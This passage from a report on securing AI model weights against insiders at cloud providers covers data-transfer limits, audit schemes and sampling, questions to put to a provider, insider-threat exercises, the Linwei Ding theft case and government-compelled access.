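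A limit of 10 GB a day is therefore much weaker than it appears. RAND recommends setting limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. The total across accounts also matters, because an insider who controlled many accounts could combine their allowances. RAND also suggests giving approved researchers 1 GB a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, these accounts could send out 600 GB a year, while a 1 percent limit for this model would allow only 20 GB.

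The limit must also be high enough for legitimate use. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of one), 10 GB holds roughly 2.5 billion tokens of plain text, which a very popular service could exceed in a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output it needs to send. To reduce output, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending summaries of results. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that would barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

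A limit on data transfer won't stop the provider's network engineers if they can raise it in software. At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more data.

A limit on network transfers does not stop a technician from walking out with a disk. It also does not protect an encrypted copy stored elsewhere if an insider can get the key, since a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long. Prompts are small too, and if a conversation takes up 10 kilobytes, a limit of 10 GB a day would still let an insider transfer a million conversations daily.

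An insider can also misuse the model where it is. If he can run it without its safeguards, he needs to take out only the answers, which may be a few pages of text. He could also alter the weights without sending anything out. The limit also does little to protect the methods used to build the model. In a later report, RAND extended its five levels to these methods and explained that they are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's knowledge.

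### What AI developers say about insiders

According to Anthropic's 2025 report, its staff need a physical security key and a second person's approval to get temporary access to model weights. Anthropic also limits outgoing data from systems that hold the weights. It called those limits preliminary and expected to lower them until removing weights undetected became very difficult. Companies that host its models must have equivalent protections, including code review by more than one person, audit logs and measures against insiders.

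Anthropic meant these protections to resist "basic" insiders, whom it defined as people with neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process weights. It classed anyone who had such access, or could request it, as a "sophisticated" insider and treated that risk as out of scope. If this definition applies to cloud staff, an engineer who can request a host login is out of scope even if she has never requested one.

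It is disputed whether Anthropic's security commitments cover attacks by cloud provider staff. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that weights are at most as secure as the company hosting them. Anthropic had committed to resisting corporate espionage teams, and Habryka thought this had to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He read "insiders" in the policy as Anthropic's own staff. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applies its protections to cloud environments without exceptions.

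Another Anthropic employee thought "insider" naturally included partners' staff, as CISA's definition does. He had understood "sophisticated" insiders to be people authorized to access the weights, and he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to the systems instead. Habryka estimated that the broader wording covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he had expected 50 to 100.

Both men thought it unlikely that a provider's executives would order a theft from a customer, though Habryka considered it plausible enough to plan for. The provider's own two-person control would be weak protection against such a theft, because the executives could choose both people.

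Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for a public safety roadmap and a series of risk reports. The roadmap sets a goal of preventing sabotage and manipulation of models as well as theft. To learn which insiders Anthropic now plans against, a customer should read the latest risk report rather than rely on the 2025 definitions.

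The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend how well to secure models with particular dangerous capabilities. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it, so their involvement doesn't commit either company to building such a system.

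### Dividing the work with the provider

Google, Microsoft and AWS publish enough about staff access for an AI developer to find some gaps, such as missing log entries for certain models on Vertex AI. Specialist accelerator clouds such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack appear to publish less, and nothing as detailed as Google's access logs.

Some specialist clouds rent out whole servers without running their own hypervisor on them. This removes one common route to customers' data, but the provider's staff may still control the firmware, the network and the management computer used to restart each server remotely. Specialist clouds also often lease space in other companies' data centers, which adds another group of technicians. However, a specialist cloud may be more willing to give one developer a separate room or building, as SL4 requires. The developer should weigh this benefit against how little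 it may be able to learn about the provider's staff.

Contracts need clear terms because the industry uses "provider" for both sides. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), for example, uses "model provider" for the company that develops and trains the model. For a developer that rents machines and runs its own service, a sensible division would be:

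| Task | AI developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Decides how many exist and where | Discloses copies in backups, caches and host dumps |
| Keys | Holds the key and approves the software that may use it | Maintains the hardware that attestation checks |
| Staff access | Limits its own researchers; answers the provider's access requests | Screens technicians; limits host logins and firmware changes |
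| Outgoing data | Sets the limit and watches the traffic | Enforces the limit on networks it runs |
| Failed hardware | Encrypts local disks | Destroys disks and records every part it replaces |
| Prompts | Decides what to keep and who may read it | Keeps none unless the contract allows it |
| Suspected theft | Withdraws the key and shuts down its machines | Preserves its full logs and identifies the staff involved |

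The developer can check some of the provider's tasks itself, for instance by trying to send out more data than the outgoing limit allows. It needs records or an inspection to check others, such as the destruction of disks. The contract should name who may raise the limit during an outage and require approval from both companies, because engineers at either company may want it lifted to speed up the repair.

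## Auditing the controls and judging the evidence

Customers can't read a provider's approval records or watch its engineers at work. An audit partly makes up for this by having an outside firm examine the controls and report what it finds. One report can serve thousands of customers.

### What an auditor does with one control

Suppose a provider has this control: "A second authorized engineer approves every login to a host, and the access expires within 12 hours." The auditor works through four steps:

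1. **Read the control.** She settles what would count as breaking it. Does "every login" include emergencies? Can a manager's subordinate approve the manager's request? A vaguely worded control is easy to pass.
2. **Inspect the design.** She looks at the settings of the approval software and has an engineer try to approve his own request. If that works, the control has failed before she opens a single record.
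3. **Sample its operation.** From a list of the year's logins she picks, say, 25, and checks each for a ticket, a different person as approver, and an expiry time.
4. **Report exceptions.** If two of the 25 had no approver, she writes that down, along with the provider's explanation.

Asking a manager whether approvals happen is the weakest way to audit a control. Inspecting the records is better, and repeating the check is better still. In *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), FedRAMP requires assessors to confirm both that a provider has built what it documented and that the result works, and tells them not to "simply review documentation or screenshots". Assessors should also question the provider's engineers about how a measure might fail, then test the answers. This is a higher standard than checking a document for accuracy. Microsoft's security plan for the Pentagon cloud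 could pass an accuracy check even though it omitted the engineers in China.

### What a sample can find

If 1 percent of approvals are improper, each random pick has a 0.99 chance of being proper. The chance that all 25 approvals in a sample are proper is 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, so the auditor has only a 22 percent chance of picking at least one improper approval. To raise that to 95 percent, she needs a sample size *n* where 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. That gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so she needs to sample 299 approvals.

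| Improper approvals | Chance that 25 picks include one | Chance that 299 picks include one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 22% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 26% |
| A single one among 10,000 | 0.25% | 3% |

A clean sample of 25 approvals is weaker evidence than it looks. If 11 percent of all approvals were improper, the auditor would still have about a one in 20 chance of finding none.

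Sampling is good for finding repeated lapses. If engineers on the night shift regularly skip the approval, a sample of 25 records will probably include a case. A deliberate theft, however, may happen only once. To have a 95 percent chance of picking one bad approval out of 10,000, the auditor would have to examine 9,500.

The auditor would also have to recognize an improper approval when she picks one. It is easy to notice that a careless engineer has left the approver's name blank, but a thief who uses a real outage as cover leaves a complete record that looks like all the others. If she recognizes only half of the improper approvals she picks, her chance of finding one falls from 22 percent to 12 percent.

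An auditor can do better than a simple random sample. Software can check all 10,000 approvals for missing tickets and approvers, and FedRAMP notes that many well-automated providers don't need samples. She can read every record in a small, risky group, such as the 40 times engineers used emergency access. She can also compare the list of approvals with the hosts' own login records. A login that bypassed the approval system won't be on the approval list, so no sample from that list can reveal it.

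### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under all the main schemes, the provider normally chooses and pays the auditor. BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, says providers can commission auditors "of their choice" for its scheme, C5. FedRAMP can assess a service itself, but says this is extremely rare. It also lets assessors advise the providers they are assessing, unless the advice is likely to compromise their objectivity. An auditor who reports too many failures risks losing the client. Professional licensing and the fear of scandal discourage leniency, though probably more at a large accounting firm than at a small, little-known one.

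In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors who then rubber-stamped them. Development Corporate, a consultancy, reports that the investigation found identical boilerplate in 99.8 percent of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. Delve denied generating reports and said that it gives templates to independent auditors. These remain allegations, but IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable.

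None of the allegations concern AWS, Google or Microsoft. The risk is greater with a small hosting company or a new accelerator cloud. Customers of such companies should look up the audit firm and check that the report describes systems the provider runs.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | What it tests about staff access | How often | What a customer may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of the provider's chosen controls | On one date | The report, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
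| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design, and operation through samples | Over a period, often 6 to 12 months | The report, including tests and exceptions, on the same terms |
| ISO 27001 with 27017 and 27018 | How the provider manages risk, and the controls it selected | Full audit every three years, smaller ones in between | The certificate, and sometimes the list of selected controls |
| FedRAMP Rev5 | NIST's controls, including screening and separation of duties | Some every year, all within three years | A public listing; agencies can read the assessor's findings |
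| FedRAMP 20x | Broad outcomes, including just-in-time access | Every year | The same as for Rev5 |
| C5 Type 2 | Time-limited privileged access, and notice to customers | Over a period, usually repeated yearly | A detailed report, usually from the provider on request |

**SOC 2** comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The current version, *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023), combines criteria from 2017 with "points of focus", revised in 2022, for the provider and auditor to consider. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, these include cutting off remote staff's access immediately when they leave and making sure nobody approves or tests their own change.

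The SOC 2 criteria are broad, and each provider writes its own controls to meet them, so two providers can both have clean reports even if only one requires a second approval for host logins. A Type 1 auditor could approve a well-designed procedure for dismissals that nobody had ever followed, whereas a Type 2 auditor would check whether staff followed it when people left.

An **ISO 27001** certificate covers a company's system for managing security, including how it assesses risks, selects controls and reviews them. The two cloud standards add guidance to it. ISO published a second edition of 27017 in July 2026, so certificates may still refer to the 2015 edition. ISO27001security, a reference site, lists three of 27017's cloud controls: agreeing on who is responsible for what, keeping virtual environments apart, and detecting unauthorized use of cloud services. The second separates customers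 from one another, and the third is mainly the customer's concern, according to the site, so neither does much to limit the provider's engineers.

The other standard, 27018, from 2025, covers personal data that public cloud providers handle for customers. An AI developer's prompts often contain personal data, but its model weights are a trade secret and may fall outside the standard. These certificates therefore don't prove that a provider's staff can't reach the weights.

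FedRAMP is replacing its Rev5 certification, which tests NIST's controls one by one, with 20x, which tests outcomes called Key Security Indicators. In *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP made 20x widely available in June and set June 11, 2027, as the last day for new Rev5 applications. In *Time for a Change* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Rev5 status to end by the close of 2028. On November 2, FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full 20x certification at class C. In October, it was still consulting on a pilot for class D, the highest class.

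Under FedRAMP Rev5, an independent assessor must test a set list of controls every year. The list includes account management and logging, and for classes C and D it adds disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals. It leaves out every personnel control, along with separation of duties, the periodic review of privileges and the protection of logs from tampering. Assessors have to test those only once every three years, unless the last assessment found a problem. FedRAMP recommends testing every control at each assessment, so a customer should ask whether the provider does this.

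Providers must include every FedRAMP 20x indicator in a yearly assessment. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls for just-in-time authorization for all accounts and for centralized, tamper-resistant logs, which is a real advance in controlling staff access. But each indicator is only about a sentence long. The ones on access don't mention a second approver, and screening appears only in lists of related NIST controls, so a lot depends on how the assessor interprets the indicators.

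Class A is the weakest FedRAMP certification. An independent assessment is optional, and Schellman, an assessment firm, notes that providers can use an existing SOC 2 report to qualify. A customer who has already read that report may learn little more from the certification.

**C5** deals most directly with staff who access customers' data. The Art of Service's *C5 (Germany) IDM-06* paraphrases a criterion that requires privileged access to be personal, time-limited and logged, with automatic alerts for signs of misuse. The criterion in The Art of Service's *C5 (Germany) IDM-07* requires the provider to tell the customer about every access to the customer's unencrypted data, including the cause, time, duration and scope, within 72 hours or a period agreed in the contract. Customers should check that their contract doesn't waive this notice or allow months for it. A C5 Type 2 report has been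 required in German healthcare since July 2025, according to Rödl & Partner (2025).

BSI published a new version, C5:2026, in April. It has 168 criteria, up from 121. KPMG counts 14 on key management, compared with two in the old version, and notes new ones on confidential computing. Auditors will also have to show in detail how the provider met each requirement, dealt with deviations and involved subcontractors. All new audits must use C5:2026 from June 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026). Until then, many C5 reports will follow the 2020 version. The new catalog doesn't make certification cheaper, and according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, it is mainly established companies that can afford it.

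None of these schemes is specifically about model weights. An AI developer could ask its provider's auditor to add procedures from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), which covers clouds that host AI systems.

### Five kinds of evidence

An audit report is one of five kinds of evidence a customer may have. They range roughly from weakest to strongest, though the best kind depends on the claim being checked.

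A **promise in a contract** creates a duty and perhaps a right to compensation. It doesn't show that the provider keeps the promise, though a provider's lawyers may refuse to put in a contract a claim that its sales staff make freely. Compensation won't bring back stolen weights, and many contracts cap it far below what the weights are worth.

A **provider's description** explains how a control works, but the provider decides what to leave out. A detailed description is more useful because specific claims are easier to contradict. "We restrict access" could describe almost any company, whereas Google's account of how Borg rejects unreviewed programs gives an auditor details to test.

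An **audited control** is one that an outside auditor has attested to, for certain services over a certain period. The audit is usually the best available evidence about what staff do. Customers cannot observe whether a provider closes an engineer's account before the dismissal meeting, but an auditor can compare the times in the records.

In an **independent design review**, such as NCC Group's review of Nitro, outside experts assess whether the system would stop someone who ignored the rules. The Nitro review is better evidence for the claim that no operator can log in to a host than 25 well-documented approvals, as long as the provider built the design the reviewers studied and still runs it.

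A **property the customer can verify** needs the least trust, because the customer can repeat the check at any time. The AI developer can verify an attestation report before releasing its key, or have its external key system refuse a request and confirm that the read fails. Both checks are narrow and can't detect, for example, whether an engineer photographed a screen.

Customers should therefore break a provider's assurances into separate claims and find the best evidence for each. "Our staff can't access your data" might combine a verifiable claim about memory, an audited claim about support tools, and an unsupported promise about backups. The promise about backups deserves the most attention, because a thief will use the weakest route.

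### How to read an audit report

A SOC 2 or C5 report can run to well over a hundred pages. A customer interested in staff access can go through it in this order:

1. **Scope.** Start with the auditor's opinion, and check the type, the dates and the locations. If the auditor "qualified" the opinion, at least one criterion wasn't met, and the reason is worth reading first. Providers often cover the months since the audit with a "bridge letter". They write it themselves, so it counts only as a provider's description.
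2. **Excluded services.** List every service that touches the data and look for each one by name. For the AI developer, that means storage, virtual machines, accelerators, the key service and support. A new accelerator product may not be in scope yet. FedRAMP's public Marketplace has shown the certified services within each offering since November 2026.
3. **Subcontractors.** Look for the term "carve-out", which means that the auditor did not test a subcontractor's controls. If the carved-out company runs the building, the customer needs that company's report too. The Marketplace now also lists the outside resources each offering uses, and separates those with FedRAMP certification from those without.
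4. **Exceptions.** Turn to the tables of tests. If 2 of 25 former employees kept their accounts past the deadline, ask whether anyone used those accounts and how many other leavers the provider then checked. An auditor who found a few minor exceptions may have looked harder than one who found none. Also note each test's method, and discount any control that the auditor tested only by asking about it.
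5. **Controls left to the customer.** Auditors assume that customers do certain things themselves, and the report lists them under a heading such as "complementary user entity controls". Microsoft, for instance, tells customers to restrict their own privileged accounts, including those in security and management tools that can reach critical systems. If the developer gives 50 of its staff permanent administrator rights, a clean report on the provider won't help it.
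6. **Emergency access.** Search for "emergency" and "break-glass". Find out whether the control on approvals covers emergency logins, how often staff used them during the period, and whether the auditor's sample included any. If the report never mentions emergency access, ask.

### Questions to put to a provider

A large provider may answer a small customer's questions only with a link to its documentation. The customer can still use the questions to search that documentation. A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on accelerators can insist on written answers and on putting the important ones in the contract.

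Weak answers tend to use an adjective in place of the requested number, name or date. Others address a slightly different question, usually about the customer's own accounts.

| Question | A weak answer |
|---|---|
| How many of your staff and subcontractors could reach our stored data or our machines' memory? | "Only authorized personnel." Everyone with access is authorized. |
| Can anyone log in to the hosts we use? | "Not by default." Ask who can change the default, and how. |
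| Who approves access, who picks the approver, and how many requests did approvers refuse last year? | "All access requires approval", with no count, or a count of zero refusals. |
| How often did staff use emergency access last year, and who reviewed it? | "Only in exceptional circumstances." |
| Who can change the software that handles our data, and which programs run without review? | "We follow a secure development process." |
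| Who can decrypt our data without a new decision from us? | "Everything is encrypted." |
| Which kinds of staff access would be missing from the logs we see? | "You get full transparency." Google and Microsoft both publish exclusions. |
| Who can alter or delete your own access logs, and how long do you keep them? | "Our logs are immutable", without naming who administers them. |
| Can we take part in approving high-risk roles? The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *CSCs Approval for Agreed Privileged Access Roles* sets out a control for this. | "You have complete control over your users' permissions." |
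| How soon do you cut off an engineer you dismiss, counting from when? | "Promptly", or "within 24 hours" with no starting point. |
| How do you check staff hired abroad or through other companies? | "All employees pass a background check." Contractors may not be employees. |
| Which governments could order you or your staff to open our data? | "We comply with applicable law." |
| Which services, sites and subcontractors did your last audit leave out? | "We're SOC 2 certified." The answer gives no type, dates or scope. |
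| What can we test ourselves, without your help? | "Our auditors do that for you." |

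## Testing the controls against a determined insider

A provider could answer all those questions well and still lose the AI developer's weights, because each answer covers one control and a determined insider looks for a path where several controls fail together. The provider can try to find such paths first by running a table-top exercise, a meeting in which staff talk through an attack step by step without touching a live system.

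### A table-top exercise for the weights

*Insider Threats*, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes guidance that CISA published in January 2026 on building insider-threat teams from several disciplines, including physical security and cybersecurity. The exercise needs a similar mix. For the weights, that means engineers from the storage, host and key teams, a data center technician, someone from personnel, and someone who reads the alerts. Engineers usually know more than their managers about exceptions to the rules.

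The group takes one access path at a time:

1. Name a harmful act, such as "a host engineer copies the weights from memory".
2. Ask what would prevent it, and ask for proof, such as a setting or a test request that the system refused.
3. Assume that prevention has failed. Ask what would detect the act, who would see the alert, and how soon.
4. Compare that time with how long the act takes.
5. Ask who could disable both the prevention and the detection.
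6. Repeat the discussion with one control missing, for instance during an outage of the approval system.

Here is a completed table for an imaginary provider that uses most of the better controls described so far. The times are rough guesses that a real group would replace with its own.

| Path and act | What prevents it | What detects it | How soon | Who could disable both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
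| **Support tool:** an agent opens the weights under a genuine ticket | The developer's approval before access | The developer's alert on its access log | Minutes; up to five weeks if the log arrives by monthly email | The team that runs the support tool, if it also supplies the log |
| **Storage administration:** an engineer reads the file with the storage service's authority | A second approval, and tools that can't return a file's contents | The developer's own key system, which records every request | Within an hour, if software compares requests with real machine starts | Nobody at the provider |
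| **Host login:** an engineer reads the weights in memory | No login, or a second approval where logins exist | A log sent off the host, and an alarm if it stops | Minutes for the login; up to a week for what she did | The team that writes the host's software, if it also writes the logging program |
| **Software update:** a developer adds code that copies the weights | Review by a second engineer, and a check that blocks unreviewed code | A daily recheck for unreviewed code; traffic monitoring for the rest | A day; perhaps never if a reviewer approved the code | The team that maintains the check, if it also runs the monitoring |
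| **Key service:** an operator weakens the rules on who may use a key | Hardware that requires several signatures | A log of operators' commands, which another team reviews | The same day | Anyone who can replace the hardware's software and edit the log |
| **Physical access:** a technician attaches a device to a running server | Two technicians for each repair, after moving the workload elsewhere | Rack sensors, cameras, and an inspection before the server returns to service | Minutes for an opened rack; hours for the inspection | The site's security manager, if the same person controls badges and cameras |

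The last column usually deserves the most work. Suppose prevention fails against one attempt in ten, and detection misses one in five of the attempts that get through. If the two fail independently, 2 percent of attempts succeed unnoticed. If one insider in 20 can disable both controls, and so always succeeds unnoticed, the rate rises to 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9 percent. Halving the detector's misses would lower that only to about 6 percent, whereas dividing the powerful insider's job between two people would bring it back to about 2 percent. The figures are invented, but a provider where one team administers everything would probably gain more from dividing that team's powers than from buying better detectors.

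The fourth step often shows that a detector is too slow. A weekly review can't stop an insider who can copy a 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes. If a limit on outgoing data stretches the copying to 200 days, the same review gives the provider more than 25 chances to catch it.

A discussion reveals only what the participants know, so the provider should then test a few cells in practice. It can store a decoy file of random numbers, as large as the weights, and have an authorized tester try to read it. The people who monitor access should not be told beforehand. The provider should record how long it takes for a person to respond, because an alert that arrives in two minutes does little good if nobody opens it until Monday.

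The AI developer can run a smaller version of the exercise using the provider's documents and audit report. It should mark any cell it can't fill as "unknown" and ask the provider about those cells.

### What remains when every control works

Some misuse breaks no rule that software can check. An engineer may have a real fault to repair, an approved request and a permitted command. If she sees a customer's prompts during the repair, no control can undo that. The provider can only reduce what she sees, for instance by giving her access to one machine instead of a hundred.

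Collusion also remains a risk. A second approval loses most of its value if corrupt insiders can easily recruit colleagues. Those colleagues don't have to be corrupt, because people do favors for friends and former managers without asking why.

The staff who build and administer the controls are harder still to guard against. They know which alerts nobody reads, and part of their job is to silence false alarms, so a gap left on purpose can look like ordinary maintenance. Changes to detection rules therefore need a second approver from another team, just as changes to the storage service do. The customer's own records are the best protection against these insiders because nobody at the provider administers those records.

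Finally, an insider can steal slowly. Peter Williams, an Australian employee of a US defense contractor, stole eight secret software exploits between 2022 and 2025, or two or three a year, according to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). A detector that looks for unusually busy days would probably miss thefts this infrequent, so running totals for each person over a year work better.

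Random checks also help because they make slow theft riskier. If investigators examine 2 percent of sessions at random, a thief who takes everything in one session has a 2 percent chance of being checked, while one who spreads the theft over 50 sessions has about a 64 percent chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft by an employee of a large cloud provider took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined in 2019, worked on software that helps accelerators run AI workloads efficiently for Google and its cloud customers. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024).

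Ding took Google's own secrets, not customer data. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the documents covered Google's custom chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to trial evidence, he copied more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023. The indictment had alleged that he uploaded more than 500 files, an average of about ten a week, with the last upload on May 2, 2023.

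Google used software to monitor certain data transfers, and it logged uploads to outside accounts. Ding copied text from the source files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. Google's investigators still found the uploads when they searched his network history in late December 2023, 19 months after the first upload and 241 days after the last in the series. If Google had deleted its records after 180 days, as Microsoft does with most audit logs, the records of these uploads would have been gone by then.

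Google could have found Ding's previous uploads sooner. On December 2, 2023, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He then signed a statement, dated December 8, that he had destroyed every copy. Prosecutors say he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, which would be after he signed the statement. A provider that catches one suspicious upload should search the person's older activity the same day rather than rely on their explanation.

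Google finally caught him around December 29, when it learned that he had publicly presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up, Zhisuan. It locked his laptop remotely. By then he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7.

Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance on December 4, 6 and 8, while Ding was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies this person as one of his former interns. The main copying had ended seven months earlier, so the scans hid his absence rather than the theft. But Google compares badge records with network login locations to find suspicious activity, and a colleague doing Ding a favor had put false entries into those records.

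A jury convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyers later said the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproved, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). Before the verdict, they had argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's confidentiality labels made no sense. According to the indictment, Google restricted the secrets it listed to staff whose jobs related to them. Both accounts may be true of different documents. If the lawyers were right about many of them, Google applied least privilege much more loosely to its own designs than it says it does to customers' data.

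In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and on September 1 Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

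The Ding case shows that a company with extensive logs can overlook a theft for a year and a half. It does not test Google's controls on customers' data, because Ding took internal documents and needed no support ticket, customer approval or login to a customer's machine. His files were also tiny compared with model weights, so a limit on outgoing data designed to protect weights would not have stopped him.

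The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, so the case didn't test the controls against a skilled thief either. A better organized insider might not have pitched his company at a public event, and might have been harder to detect.

### What insider statistics count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, mostly from 2025. Almost a hundred organizations, including investigators, police forces and insurers, supplied the data. "Privilege misuse", in which people abuse access they legitimately hold, accounted for 3 percent of the breaches, down from 7 percent in the 2025 edition and 8 percent in the 2024 edition. These are shares of a sample that changes each year, so the fall doesn't show that insiders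 misused their access less. Other kinds of attack may have grown faster.

*Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security company Positive Technologies, reports that internal actors caused 12 percent of breaches, a figure that includes honest mistakes. System administrators, the closest match to the engineers who run a cloud, made up 19 percent of those internal actors.

Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party. Deleting a customer's databases, as Muneeb Akhter did at Opexus, would not qualify by itself, and neither would a theft that nobody has discovered.

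Carnegie Mellon University's figures come from a different kind of sample, the insider cases that its cybersecurity center, CERT, has collected since 2001. CERT had more than 700 cases when it published a guide to them. Its *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* says that a US court had found the insider guilty in every case. The statistics in Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* likewise exclude incidents settled out of court. The figures therefore omit cases in which an employer quietly dismissed a thief to avoid publicity.

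Surveys produce much higher numbers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) reproduces annual surveys from 2004 to 2018, in which between about a third and just over half of organizations reported an insider incident. This doesn't contradict Verizon, because many organizations can each have one insider incident among dozens of outside attacks. The surveys are also old, and they depend on what each respondent noticed and chose to call an incident.

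Undetected cases make the totals too low, and they also make the known cases unrepresentative, because careful insiders are caught less often. If half of 80 careless thieves are caught but only one of 20 careful thieves is, the records will show 40 careless thieves and one careful one. Careful thieves are 20 percent of the real group but about 2 percent of the known cases, so a provider that bases its detectors on known cases will build them to catch careless thieves.

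### How little is public about cloud staff

There is no well-known public case in which an employee of AWS, Microsoft or Google used administrative access to steal a cloud customer's data. The nearest examples involve consumer accounts. In 2010, after press reports that an engineer had looked into teenagers' accounts, Google said it had dismissed him for breaking its privacy rules. In 2021 the news site Motherboard reported, from an internal document, that Google had dismissed dozens of people over three years for misusing data or systems.

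In 2019, Paige Thompson stole data from Capital One through a badly configured firewall in the bank's own cloud account. An outsider could have done the same, but people sometimes cite the theft as an insider case because she had once worked at AWS.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety. Providers don't normally announce dismissals, and most laws on reporting breaches concern personal data, so a provider might not have to report the theft of a model. MITRE, a US nonprofit that studies insider threats, receives case files from companies and government agencies but keeps the data private. If each theft from a cloud customer had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, and there had been ten such thefts, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

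### What tighter control costs

Better evidence would help providers decide how much control is worth having, because every added check slows work or intrudes on someone. Slower repair is the easiest of these effects to measure. If a training job on 16,000 accelerators stops whenever one machine fails, a 20-minute wait for an approver wastes about 5,300 accelerator-hours. Spare machines avoid most of this waste, since the job can restart with a spare while the faulty machine waits for a second technician. For a developer with weights worth protecting, keeping a few spares may be better than exempting repairs from the check.

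Slow procedures can also create new weaknesses, because engineers who wait too long for approval may share passwords or keep their own copy of the data. A provider should therefore track how long approvals take as carefully as how many requests it refuses.

Monitoring burdens honest staff in ways that are harder to measure. According to the indictment, Google collected employees' badge times, login locations and file transfers, and automatically limited network access for staff traveling to certain countries, including China. The travel rule applies equally to a thief and to an engineer visiting her parents in Shanghai. Such limits are defensible when they depend on where a laptop is. If they turn into suspicion of everyone with family in China, the provider will treat many loyal people unfairly and may lose some of them. The law may also restrict monitoring. In Germany, for example, companies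 with a works council, an elected body that represents employees, need its agreement before they introduce software that can monitor staff.

Lost trust can weaken the controls. They rely on approvers to refuse colleagues' requests and on staff to report odd behavior, and people may stop doing so if they expect the security team to treat them as suspects too. Providers can limit the damage by explaining what they record and who may read it, and by applying the same rules to executives. They can also remove access altogether where the work allows it, since engineers have less reason to resent a host that nobody can log in to than software that records their every command.

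## Assessing what a government can compel

The controls described so far depend on the provider wanting to stop whoever is taking the data. That condition no longer holds when a government orders the provider to take it. A government can compel access by ordering the company to act, ordering an employee to act without telling the company, or threatening someone on the staff. It can also secretly recruit an insider.

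### Who receives the order

Suppose a US court issues a warrant for the AI developer's stored weights. The provider's lawyers check it and may try to narrow it. If they accept it, an engineer requests temporary access, a colleague approves the request, and software records the command the engineer runs. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, no officer has to be present, so the provider's staff can collect the data.

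The government has obtained the file even though every control worked as designed. Two-person control stops people who act without the company's authority, but this engineer has that authority. An auditor who later sampled this approval would rightly mark it as proper. AWS commits in its customer agreement to preventing staff access "for any unauthorized purposes", and a valid court order would presumably count as authorization.

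A government's order to an employee may never reach the provider's lawyers. An intelligence officer might order an engineer visiting her parents abroad to copy a file, and forbid her to tell her employer. In the provider's systems she looks like any other insider, so approvals, safe proxies and limits on outgoing data still apply. These controls also protect her, because she can truthfully tell the officer that she cannot get the file.

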